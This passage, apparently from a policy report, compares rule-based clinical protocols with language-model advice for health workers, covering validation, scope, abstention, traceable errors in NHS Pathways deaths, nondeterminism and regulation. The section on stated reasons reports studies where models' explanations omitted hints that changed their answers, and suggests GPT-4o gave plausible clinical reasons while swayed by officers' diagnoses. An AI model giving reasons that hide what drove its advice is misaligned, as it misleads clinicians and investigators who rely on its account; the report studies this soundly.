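| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic reviewers valued this more than the clinic's physicians did. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training and high blood pressure can cause harm years later. But the physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is correct.

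The physicians at the clinic were also an imperfect standard. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had abnormal results, and the physicians, like the health workers, had failed to order a test for most of them. The physicians also had information the health workers lacked, including test results, which probably inflated the number of errors they found. That affects both plans equally, so it should not hide an improvement.

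The advice itself was part of the problem. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify these changes and found that 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. To test whether poor notes were to blame, they gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. Its advice on tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

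The study covered only two clinics in one dry season, and the model it tested was already dated. Nobody acted on the plans, so the study cannot show whether patients would have recovered better. Many of the cases were also beyond the health workers' usual work, as they said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

Even so, the Kano result weakens the best evidence for AI Consult. The physicians who rated Penda's records also saw only written notes, so the result strengthens the suspicion that some of the improvement they found was in the notes rather than in the care. It does not prove this, because the two tools used different models and instructions. But a developer who wants convincing evidence should have someone examine at least some of the patients.

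### When the model or the rules change

Validation applies to one version of a tool. When designers change a protocol, they can repeat the old tests with almost no effort. If a new rule for coughs accidentally changes the advice on diarrhoea, a test should fail. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, which covers patients with several symptoms at once, describes hundreds of test cases kept with their expected results to be rerun after any change. *Development of the ADFICE_IT clinical decision support system* describes a tool for reducing the use of drugs that make falls more likely. The tool's developers wrote a test for every rule and run the tests each time they alter the software.

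Rerunning the tests does not show that the new rule is clinically better, and it is still unknown whether the designers of ePOCT+ were right to halve e-POCT's CRP threshold.

Replacing a language model can change every answer at once, and the clinic may have no choice about when to do it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the o1-mini model used in Kano was shut down on 27 October 2025, three months before the study's results appeared. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o versions in three months, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access. The journal had accepted the Kenyan trial's paper only that June, so its results will describe a model that stayed on general sale for about seven months after acceptance.

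It is unclear which version of GPT-4o the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues call it the May 2025 release, but OpenAI's shutdown notices list dated versions of the main model from May, August and November 2024, and none from May 2025. Anyone repeating the trial exactly would first have to establish which version it used.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, as the replacement. In November 2026 the company also released healthcare versions of several newer models, and these versions can search a dedicated index of medical sources, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The new models very probably give better advice than GPT-4o did. But a better model can still behave differently in ways that matter to a clinic, for example by raising so many red alerts that officers stop reading them.

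OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests before switching. Clinics could do this with stored records, much as protocol designers rerun their test cases. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the inputs, outputs and physicians' scores for 2,000 cases within a year of publication, which would make a useful test set. But a new model will word almost every answer differently, so physicians have to score the answers again. A clinic could avoid forced changes by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it would miss the improvements in newer models.

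Changes in disease patterns also affect both kinds of tool, even if the software stays the same. The Kano advice removed about 23 malaria tests from the plans of 575 patients. Dropping 23 tests at random would miss about one infection at most in the dry season, when under 3% were infected, but about seven if 30% had malaria, as might happen in a bad rainy season. A fixed rule has the same weakness, because a threshold that suits one level of disease can be wrong for another, but its designers can at least see which thresholds to reconsider.

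### Protocols take years as well

Supporters of language models can fairly reply that this comparison favors protocols. The e-POCT study dates from 2014, and the ePOCT+ trials did not finish enrolling patients until 2023. The resulting tool is for children under 15. Extending it to adults with chest pain or to pregnant women would require new rules, panels and trials. The team behind WHO's antenatal care tool, described in *Building a Digital Tool*, had to build its own decision trees and invent patients to test them all.

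Extending a protocol to another country takes more work. Small teams that included national child health experts drafted separate versions of ePOCT+ for Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India, and each version went through its own review. The later teams could start from the Tanzanian rules, which presumably saved time, but they still had to adapt the rules to local diseases, drugs and guidelines.

One language model can cover all these patients, and one trial can include them all, but the trial would provide little evidence about each condition. Suppose a clinic network recorded 30,000 visits without harm. A disease that accounts for one visit in 100 would supply only 300 of them, enough to rule out harm rates above about 1 in 100 for patients with that disease. A disease seen once in 1,000 visits would supply 30, and the advice could still be harming a tenth of patients with that disease.

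Trials of protocols include just as few cases of rare diseases as trials of language models do. But a protocol's designers can test its rules for a rare disease as completely as its rules for a cold, and a specialist can read those rules before health workers see a child with the disease.

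## Patients and questions outside a tool's scope

If a 40-year-old with chest pain comes to a clinic that has only ePOCT+ for digital support, the health worker gets no advice, because the protocol is for children. The protocol stops or proposes a referral when an answer falls outside its written limits. A language model will give advice about the same patient, even if nobody has ever tested it on chest pain. A health ministry therefore has to weigh leaving some patients without advice against giving others advice that nobody has checked.

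### How many patients a children's protocol would miss

The ages that Agweyu and colleagues report for the Kenyan trial of AI Consult give an upper limit for one network of city clinics.

| Age | Patients | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 2,156 | 2,156 | 23% |
| 5 to 17 | 1,397 | 3,553 | 38% |
| 18 to 55 | 5,658 | 9,211 | 99% |
| Over 55 | 136 | 9,347 | 100% |

A tool limited to children under five, like IMCI, could have advised on at most 23% of these patients. A tool for children under 15, like the Tanzanian edition of ePOCT+, could have advised on at most 38%. The 38% includes patients aged 15 to 17, whom the trial grouped with younger children. If the patients aged 5 to 17 were spread evenly by age, about 1,075 of them were under 15 and the share falls to about 35%, leaving roughly two in three patients without advice.

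The trial left out emergencies and planned visits, so its data don't cover everyone who came to the clinics. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 of the same clinics' records from 2024 and found almost the same age distribution, with 24% of patients under five and 39% under 18. A rural public clinic could have a quite different mix of patients.

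A ministry can also use more than one protocol. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) sorts written cases by their main clinical problem instead of the patient's age, and puts 61.5% of a set of Kenyan primary-care cases under maternal, newborn, child, or sexual and reproductive health. Protocols for those four areas might cover well over a third of patients. That estimate is uncertain because the share of written cases may differ from the share of actual visits, and because a language model did the sorting.

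### What it costs to widen a protocol

The tools that preceded ePOCT+ covered children from two months to five years old. Tan and colleagues extended the range down to newborns, who are the most likely to die, and in some countries up to 15 years. They also hoped that health workers would use the tool more if they did not need a different one for older children. In the Tanzanian trial, 4.4% of the visits managed with the study software were for infants under two months and 12.6% were for children aged 5 to 14, so the old age limits would have excluded about one in six of these visits.

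To choose new conditions, the team considered how common each one was, how much death, illness or outbreak risk it carried, and whether a primary care clinic could diagnose and treat it. The additions included injuries, urinary infections and abdominal pain. Earlier studies had found injuries in 4.3% to 21.6% of outpatient visits and urinary infections in 5.9% to 19.7%. In the trial, only 1.7% of children over two months came with an injury, poisoning or similar complaint, and 2.2% with a urinary or genital one. These figures are not fully comparable, because some of the earlier ones come from an emergency department and a urinary infection may show only as a fever. Still, the new branches probably served fewer children than the earlier studies suggest.

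Each new condition needs questions to distinguish it from similar ones, and every question takes time. Tan and colleagues saved some time by combining several signs into a single judgement, such as whether a child's breathing is bad enough to need referral. Training also gets harder as conditions are added. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers could not cover every diagnosis in ePOCT+, and health workers often rejected diagnoses such as "Suspicion of Tuberculosis" and "Prevention and Screening", apparently because they did not understand their purpose.

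Gathering evidence takes the most resources. To learn which five signs best predict death, researchers need 50 deaths, by the common rule of thumb of ten per sign. About one child in 1,000 died in the Tanzanian trial, so they would have to follow 50,000 children, which Tan calculates is a year's patients at 28 clinics. Children aged 5 to 14 make up an eighth of visits, so studying them alone would take a year's patients at about 220 clinics, and more if older children die less often than younger ones.

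### Two illnesses at once, or one that is not on the list

Many children have more than one complaint. In the Tanzanian trial, children over two months old had an average of about 1.5 kinds of complaint each (the percentages for the different kinds add up to about 150). A protocol can propose a diagnosis for each complaint separately, so a child with a cough and diarrhoea may go home with amoxicillin and rehydration salts.

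This works as long as the illnesses do not affect each other. When they do, someone has to write a rule for the combination, as the designers of e-POCT did for children with malaria, because malaria itself raises CRP. The Rwandan edition of ePOCT+ has 144 diagnoses for children over two months, which makes 10,296 possible pairs, and one more diagnosis would add 144 pairs. Most pairs do not need a rule, but a clinician has to decide which ones do.

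A language model does not need combinations of problems to be listed in advance. In the 2024 Penda records, an officer had recorded only a runny nose as the diagnosis for a 25-year-old woman. GPT-4o identified anaemia from her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the officer added. For a child with a cough and abdominal pain, the model flagged a long history of soiling and suggested constipation. The officer then examined the child and prescribed laxatives, a change of diet and a toilet routine. A protocol could have managed either case only if its writers had included it.

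The model also omitted some possible diagnoses. For a five-year-old who had had a runny nose and snored for a month, it focused on sinusitis and did not mention enlarged adenoids, a common cause of snoring in children. Kenyan physicians judged the list of possible diagnoses incomplete in 15% of the answers and strong in 83%.

Complaints that fit none of the protocol's categories were fairly rare in Tanzania. Health workers recorded one as "other" for 3.1% of the children over two months and 6.8% of the younger infants. The health worker has to add a diagnosis for these complaints without help, but can see that the protocol doesn't cover them. A language model's answer looks much the same whether it handles the illness well or badly.

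### Advice that does not fit the clinic

A language model can have the relevant medical knowledge but give advice that is wrong for where the patient lives. GPT-4o wrongly flagged an oxygen saturation of 95%, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and this could have led an officer to order tests for a well patient. The ePOCT+ rule for severe pneumonia would not have flagged that reading, because its cut-off is 90%. A fixed cut-off can also cause false alarms, since healthy people in much higher towns may fall below it.

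GPT-4o also suggested tests that Penda's clinics could not do and drugs that were not on the local list, but it is hard to tell how often. According to the study's discussion, inappropriate recommendations were often of this kind, yet the physicians put only 3 of the 115 harmful answers in the category for advice that did not suit the culture or setting. In 316 records, they saw a local limit that the answer had to respect, and they judged that the model had fully adapted to it in 309 of them. They may have counted an unavailable drug as a wrong drug, and a patient's notes would not normally show which drugs the pharmacy has run out of.

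The loss of trust these errors cause may do more damage than any single bad suggestion. Officers told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool when it recommended things they could not get, and the researchers believe this led them to ignore good advice as well. That is plausible, though haste and habit could explain much of this behaviour.

Penda can correct such errors by adding local facts to the model's instructions, as it did for a Kenyan cough syrup. This carries its own risk, because in one case printed in the study, the model's answer followed the wording of the instructions instead of the patient's needs. Penda's clinics are also unusually well equipped, with laboratories and access to imaging, so a village post would presumably get more suggestions it could not use.

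### Do models say when they don't know?

Language models would be much safer outside their competence if their responses reliably acknowledged ignorance, requested the missing finding or recommended referral, but studies from 2026 suggest that their responses often don't.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, took difficult real cases from a medical journal and replaced the right answer with "none of the above", leaving three wrong ones. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time; otherwise they picked a wrong answer. When the option was "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of cases, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. When it was "I need assistance", GPT-5.2 chose it in 20%. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but the gap between that ability and their ability to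 decline generally grew with size. The exam format encourages models to pick an answer, so a clinic's tool with clear instructions to refer might do better.

A model's caution seems to depend more on how designers set up the question than on what information is missing. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) deleted essential details from medical exam questions and gave the questions to a range of models, including GPT-4.1. Adding an option to abstain affected the models' caution more than deleting the details did. Designers can use this finding because they can always offer the option, but a model that mostly responds to the option is not judging very well whether it has enough information.

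More cautious models also tend to be less helpful. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports that, in psychiatric cases, models that held back more often when information was lacking generally also held back more often when there was enough. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, measured this tradeoff for one model, Qwen 3.8 27B. They showed it 50 invented patients at four stages, from a quarter of the findings to all of them. A version that could only diagnose or abstain made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. Letting the model ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician averted 14 of the wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. New correct diagnoses made up for part of that loss.

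Yang and Wu gave the same 200 situations to Qwen, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and at least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of them. When given every finding, Qwen still asked for more information in half the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%. Nobody had established the right action for each situation, so the test cannot show which model's choices were most sensible. The disagreement does mean that a clinic could get a very different threshold for referral if it changed its model.

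Evidence on referral is mixed. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented fever cases based on Nigerian clinics, and no model recommended local treatment for any of the 100 patients who needed emergency referral. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a program that always answered "refer today" would get the same perfect score, and the researchers counted answers as safe even when their software could not find a decision in them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the right level of urgency in 67.5% of cases. One author, who sells a tool built on Claude, set the correct answers alone.

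Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how models answered patients' questions about respiratory problems. Each model gave 50 answers on high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. A health worker would usually supply better information than a patient does, so these rates may overstate the errors a clinic would see.

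Designers can also impose limits from outside the model. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 chatbot for community health workers in India that answers only from documents selected by doctors. If it finds no answer there, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. The health worker then receives their most common answer. In a pilot from March to May 2024, staff of the charity behind the project asked the chatbot 374 questions. They marked 273 answers as accurate and complete, 17 as incomplete and 9 as wrong, and the chatbot declined the other 75 questions.

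The chatbot declined one question in five, mostly for the wrong reason. Many of the refusals came from faulty transcription or translation. For example, the software changed "ASHA", the health workers' title, to "hope", the English meaning of the Hindi word. The health workers who later used the chatbot trusted it partly because it told them when it could not answer. The nurse-midwives worried about the extra work and being held responsible for their answers.

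### Is no advice safer than untested advice?

People who favour protocols answer that when a tool gives no advice, the patient still gets ordinary care, which is no worse than before, whereas untested advice can turn a sound plan into a dangerous one. Health workers cannot be relied on to notice when this happens. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* calls for a tool's intended use and referral thresholds to be explicit and tested, though it does not reject language models. It proposes five tests, including whether the evidence reflects real clinics and whether people can review and correct the tool's decisions, and says that failing any one should slow expansion.

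Supporters of language models reply that ordinary care is itself dangerous, and the 2024 Penda records support this, particularly for adults, whom a children's protocol does not cover. In notes that officers wrote before the model gave any advice, physicians saw a risk of severe or life-threatening harm for 100 of 894 adults (11%), compared with 37 of 575 patients under 18 (6%). Among the adults, the model's advice led officers to remove or reduce a risk in 72 records, while harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 38. These figures are based on physicians' opinions of written notes, not patients' outcomes, but they are evidence that giving no advice is not always the safer choice.

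"Untested" also covers very different situations. The Kenyan trial included 5,794 adults, and Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect varied with age. GPT-4o's advice for adults with common complaints at Penda had been through a large trial, even though the trial did not prove a benefit. Its advice for adults with rare diseases had hardly been tested, and the case for the tool staying silent is much stronger for them.

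The answer also depends on what other help is available when a case falls outside the tool's scope. A health worker who can phone a physician loses little when a protocol offers no further guidance. If the only alternative is a hospital that few families reach, a recommendation to refer may leave the patient untreated, and even imperfect advice could be worth having.

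## Tracing and correcting a wrong recommendation

A tool used with enough patients will eventually produce advice that harms one of them. Somebody then has to find out what the health worker entered, what the software displayed and why, and whether the same entries would produce the same advice again. Whoever corrects the fault also has to check that the correction doesn't worsen the advice for other patients.

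A protocol's wrong recommendations should be easy to trace and correct, since each one comes from a written rule. England has an unusually detailed public record of what happens in practice. Call handlers for its 111 health advice line, and for more than half of its 999 emergency services, work through a protocol called NHS Pathways. Most are not clinicians and they cannot see the patient, so they depend on the protocol's questions even more than a nurse with a tablet does.

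Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, must send a report to anyone who could prevent similar deaths, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 such reports about NHS Pathways from 2015 onwards, and coroners have written more since. The reports trace individual mistakes closely, but they cover only deaths that reached a coroner, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for a tool that handles over 2.5 million assessments a month.

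### A question the caller did not understand

In December 2023 Roman Barr, aged 22, had a severe asthma attack. His family called the ambulance service three times, and the call handlers put him in Category 2, the second most urgent class. No ambulance was free for several hours, so his parents drove him to hospital. His heart stopped on the way, and he died shortly after they arrived.

In the coroner's report *Roman Barr*, Lee (2026) traced Roman's ambulance category largely to one question. To detect shock, call handlers using NHS Pathways ask whether the patient is "a deathly colour". Roman's father, who had explained that his son had a darker skin tone, did not understand the question. Roman's lips were bluish, but the call handler did not ask about them. Lee concluded that clearer wording would probably have led to a Category 1 response, for which an ambulance should arrive in about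 ten minutes.

NHS England (2026), which maintains the software, replied with a dated history of the rule for severe asthma. In June 2025, after the local ambulance service raised Roman's death, it had changed the conditions for Category 1:

- Before: severe breathing difficulty, with both an altered mental state and signs of shock.
- After: severe breathing difficulty, with either an altered mental state or signs of shock.

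Anyone can see what changed, when and why, but the new rule corrects a different fault from the one Lee found. If a caller does not understand the question about colour, the call handler may still record no signs of shock, and the patient will then reach Category 1 only if the handler notices confusion, agitation or drowsiness. A review after the death had recommended rewording the question, but the people responsible for the content did not accept this. NHS England points instead to on-screen notes, which it revised in 2020 with darker skin in mind, and to training that it added in 2021, but both were already in place when Roman's father called.

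### The rule or the answer?

Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis in July 2022. In the days before, his mother had called 111 and 999 and said that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. The local 999 service used the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a different rule-based system from NHS Pathways. Wiltshire (2026) reports in *Theo Tuikubulau* that the mother's description led to Category 1 under MPDS but Category 2 under NHS Pathways.

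NHS England (2026) reviewed both systems and decided that neither needed changing, because both would give Category 1 to a child fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness. Wiltshire asked how both could give the same category when the inquest had heard that they had triaged Theo correctly but reached different results. NHS England then had each system's provider run a test call. Both calls ended in Category 1, provided the call handler recorded the child as not fully conscious (NHS England, *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, 2026).

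The test call is a good example of what fixed rules make possible, but it did not settle Wiltshire's question. The two systems still treat a conscious toddler who is fighting for breath differently, according to the written rules that NHS England sent with its answer. NHS Pathways requires a few more questions and may still assign Category 2, whereas MPDS assigns Category 1 whether or not the child is conscious. A parent could therefore get a different category depending on which number they dialled. NHS England has a serious reason not to raise the category of every child with blue lips, since too many Category 1 calls could delay ambulances for the sickest patients. It instead advised call centres to count a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness as unconscious.

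In other cases, the call handler used the wrong questions or did not carry out the advice. Christine Clegg, aged 79, fell from her bed in a care home in 2025, and a member of staff told 111 that she had "put herself on the floor" and had a bump on her head. The call handler used the questions for scratches and minor wounds, which led to first-aid advice, and Clegg later died of a bleed around the brain. Robinson (2026) points out in *Christine Clegg- Prevention of future deaths report* that the questions for head injuries lead to a clinician even if the caller answers no to all of them, and suggests barring injuries above the neck from the minor-wounds questions. A reader can work out the effect of this change without running any software. Callers with head injuries would no longer get first-aid advice alone, but a parent whose child had a scratched cheek would also have to wait for a clinician.

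Sandra Millard, aged 81, called 111 in May 2024 because she could not get out of her chair. NHS England (2025) found that the software had recommended that she speak to a clinician immediately, but the call handler ended the call and arranged for a clinician to ring back. According to *Ambulance procedures to change after Berkshire woman dies* (Green, 2025), the clinician tried four times and found the line engaged each time. A neighbour found her dead the next day. The ambulance service agreed to have call handlers ask anyone who cannot move whether somebody is with them.

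In all of these cases, investigators could establish what the rules would do with a given set of answers. It was harder to establish whether the answers were right, but they could check recordings of the calls. Clinics do not normally record examinations, so an investigator who finds "38 breaths a minute" in an ePOCT+ record can work out exactly which rule it triggered but not whether anyone counted the breaths.

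### Deciding on a change

Each release of NHS Pathways has a number, so investigators can find the wording that call handlers were given. After Karl Bolam died in August 2018, NHS Digital (2021), which ran the software at the time, established that his ambulance service had been using release 16.0.1. Under that release, the call handler would have told him "don't ring anyone else in case we need to call you back". The coroner worried that patients waiting alone for a delayed ambulance were not encouraged to call someone.

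In February 2019, the ambulance service had already asked for call handlers to tell patients who were alone to phone somebody. When ambulance services discussed the proposal in July, it did not win a majority, because a patient on the phone might miss a call from the ambulance service, the instruction would lengthen calls, and relatives might arrive after the ambulance and ring 999 again. They agreed on a compromise: callers may ring someone straight away and should then try to keep the line free. This took effect in January 2020, 11 months after the request. No automated test could have identified the side effects they had raised, because these concern what people do after the call.

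Some requests to change a protocol fail. Muluembet Yohanes died in February 2025 after brain surgery, and the London Ambulance Service wanted recent neurosurgery added to the notes that help call handlers choose between sets of questions. NHS England (2026) refused, saying that the tool works from symptoms and cannot cover every possible operation. Call handlers do ask some callers about surgery in the last seven days, but a call can reach an outcome before that question comes up. After the death of Hannah Royle, a disabled girl who could not speak, NHS Digital (2021) and two medical colleges reviewed the questions on abdominal pain and left them unchanged. They concluded that the call handlers should have passed the calls to a clinician. The system's owners have to give their reasons in public, so critics who think they blame staff too readily can dispute those reasons.

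NHS Pathways issues a new release about every 12 weeks, with compulsory training for staff, and call centres audit a sample of calls every month. The notes for release 52.2.0, published in June, list each change (NHS Pathways, 2026). One change sends some patients with painless skin lumps to less urgent care, partly to reduce demand on family doctors. If one of those lumps turns out to be cancer, an investigator can find the change, its date and the reason for it. Few health ministries have an organisation like this maintaining their protocols, and written rules are much less useful without one.

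### An answer that followed the prompt

No language model for health workers seems to have a comparable public record of investigated deaths. The best available example is a case from Penda Health's clinics in 2024, when officers were using GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes the case as "prompt overfitting", meaning the model's answer reflected the wording of Penda's instructions more than the patient's needs.

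Establishing what happened is straightforward because Penda's database kept the text sent to the model, including the officer's own notes, and the model's replies. An investigator may learn more from those notes than from a protocol's fixed answers.

The cause is harder to prove. Wording in the instructions that resembles the answer is a good reason for suspicion, but the model might have given the same advice without it. Penda could test this by deleting that wording, sending the same patient's record again and checking whether the advice disappears. It would have to run each version of the instructions many times, because the answer can change even when the instructions and the record stay the same.

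### Why a low temperature does not ensure the same answer

A model sometimes picks a less likely fragment of text even at a temperature of 0.1, the low setting that Agweyu and colleagues used in the Kenyan trial. The software raises the ratio between two fragments' probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, so a setting of 0.1 raises it to the tenth power. A fragment half as likely as the most likely one then has about one chance in a thousand of replacing it.

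When two words are almost equally likely, the model's choice between them can still vary at a low temperature. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", a ratio of 0.88. A temperature of 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power, which is 0.29, so the model would still write "have" about 22% of the time.

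At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, but which word is most probable can change with the computing conditions. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same question under different conditions, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. One different word early on can lead to a different answer, because the model picks each word based on the ones before it.

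The probabilities shift because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

Suppliers of language models process requests from many customers together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change how the computer groups its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that model services vary even at a temperature of zero. A patient in Nairobi could therefore get different advice depending on how busy the supplier's computers were.

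How much this matters in a clinic is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. For the two models that answer directly, as GPT-4o does, it was about 2 points. The study did not test medical advice, and much of the variation in a clinic might be harmless changes of wording.

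Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a small open model gave identical output 1,000 times, but the computers handled 61.5% less work in the same time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with later software. Even with the larger slowdown, the 4 cents per patient that Penda paid would become about 10 cents if fees rose in proportion. A clinic that runs its own model could choose to bear the extra expense, but one that rents a model can do so only if the supplier offers the option.

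A supplier can also change the model itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that suppliers may switch to a new version under the same name without announcing it, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility of a supplier substituting a cheaper or less precise version. An investigator may therefore be questioning a different model from the one that gave the advice. Asking for a dated version reduces this risk until the supplier retires that version, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o.

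### Stated reasons

Asking the model why it gave the advice does not replace the steps above, because the model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may not describe the computation that produced the advice. The same is true of the reason AI Consult supplies with each alert.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough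 size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

These are older models, and newer ones may explain themselves more accurately. But in the clinic, the officer's diagnosis in the record can influence a model the way the professor's remark did. When GPT-4o endorsed officers' existing mistakes in the 2024 Penda records, it may have been swayed by the officer's diagnosis but given plausible clinical reasons instead. A model that declines "for lack of information" may also be giving only part of the reason, since the option to abstain affected models' caution more than missing details did in the 2026 tests by Machcha and colleagues.

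A model's stated reason is still useful for checking its advice, but much less useful for finding and repairing a fault in the model. If the model recommends stopping an antibiotic because the stool test found no parasites, the officer can check the test result and the guideline, and judge the argument without knowing how the model produced it.

### Are logs, frozen versions and samples enough?

Supporters of language models reply that a clinic can trace a wrong recommendation without a written rule behind each answer. It can log every input and output with the exact model version and settings, keep that version fixed for as long as possible, and have physicians review a regular sample. To find a cause, investigators can change one detail of a stored record at a time and rerun the model. For example, they could remove the clinical officer's diagnosis and see how often the model still reaches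 the same one. Supporters can add that supervisors investigate officers' own mistakes from notes and conversation, also without a written rule for each decision.

This is a good reply for detection, though the samples have to be fairly large. Suppose that 7.8% of answers contain potentially harmful advice, as in the 2024 review, and that physicians check 100 answers a month. They would expect about eight harmful answers and might raise the alarm at 16, which would rarely happen by chance. If an update doubled the rate of harmful advice, they would reach 16 in only about half of the months. With 300 answers a month and an equally strict threshold, they would detect the increase in more than nine months out of ten. Both figures assume that the physicians score consistently, but Penda's reviewers did not.

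A wrong recommendation is harder to correct safely in a language model than in a rule-based protocol. Penda can reword the model's instructions after a case of prompt overfitting, but the model receives those instructions for other patients too, and officers used the tool in 36,670 visits in three months of 2024. A sentence that corrects the advice for one complaint could alter it for another. Rerunning the model on stored records will reveal many such changes, but it cannot prove that the old mistake will never return. Editing one rule in a protocol can also do harm, but its designers can work out which patients the edit affects.

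This level of auditability may well be acceptable for a tool that comments on an officer's plan, provided somebody monitors the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* calls for continuous monitoring like that for new drugs, but doubts that developers and clinics will take on the burden unless regulators require it.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 does not count decision-support software for health professionals as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to explain the software's method and the data behind it in plain language. Software that does not meet these conditions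 can still be sold, but it is regulated as a device.

A protocol can meet this condition by displaying the rule and the answers that triggered it. A language model might meet it by citing a guideline passage that the officer can look up. The condition seems to require only that the professional can judge the recommendation, so a model could perhaps meet it with a medically sound explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the recommendation. It also depends on the professional having the time and knowledge to review the basis, which is a lot to expect in an 11-minute visit.

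The European Union regulates both kinds of tool more strictly. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must generally assess it. Manufacturers must also monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, including automatic logs, human oversight and enough information for users to interpret the output. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so these duties would apply to a tool like AI Consult but probably not to ePOCT+. The AI Act's duties had not taken effect for medical devices by December 2026.

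WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the class of AI that includes GPT-4o, recommends that governments require independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale. The guidance is not itself binding.

Data protection laws in Kenya and Rwanda restrict significant decisions made solely by automated means. These restrictions probably do not apply to AI Consult or ePOCT+, because a health worker makes the final decision with both. It is also unclear how the two countries' medical device regulators would treat a language model that advises clinicians. PATH lists regulatory pathways and accountability among what countries still have to define. Until they do, a Kenyan clinic network that wants a version of a model identified by date, and warning of any update, will mostly have to negotiate these with the supplier.

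## Whether hybrid designs keep the guarantees of protocols

Protocols give traceable advice but need extra data entry. Language models avoid that by working from ordinary notes, but they follow no written rule. Hybrid designs try to give each part the job it does better. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) argues for this division, using childhood appendicitis as its example. It says that language models interpret free text well but diagnose unreliably, partly because their answers can change with the wording of the question or the order of the facts. The paper's system therefore uses a language model only to turn notes into data, and a conventional statistical model makes the prediction.

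A protocol offers five guarantees: it gives the same advice for the same answers, gives only approved advice, ties that advice to a traceable rule, stops when a case falls outside its limits, and changes only when a new version is issued. The number of these guarantees a hybrid keeps depends on which steps the language model takes over.

### The model reads the notes and rules decide

A nurse could type a few lines about the two-year-old girl with a cough instead of answering the tablet's questions. A language model could use those lines to fill in the answers, such as 38 breaths a minute and no convulsions, and the ePOCT+ rules would then run as they do now.

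Nurses in India already use a system of this kind. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborns, and its nurses have to spot the emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the software that helps them. In the first, a language model used a list of danger signs to classify messages as emergencies or not. To understand a mistake, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time, and every change to the instructions required a full new evaluation.

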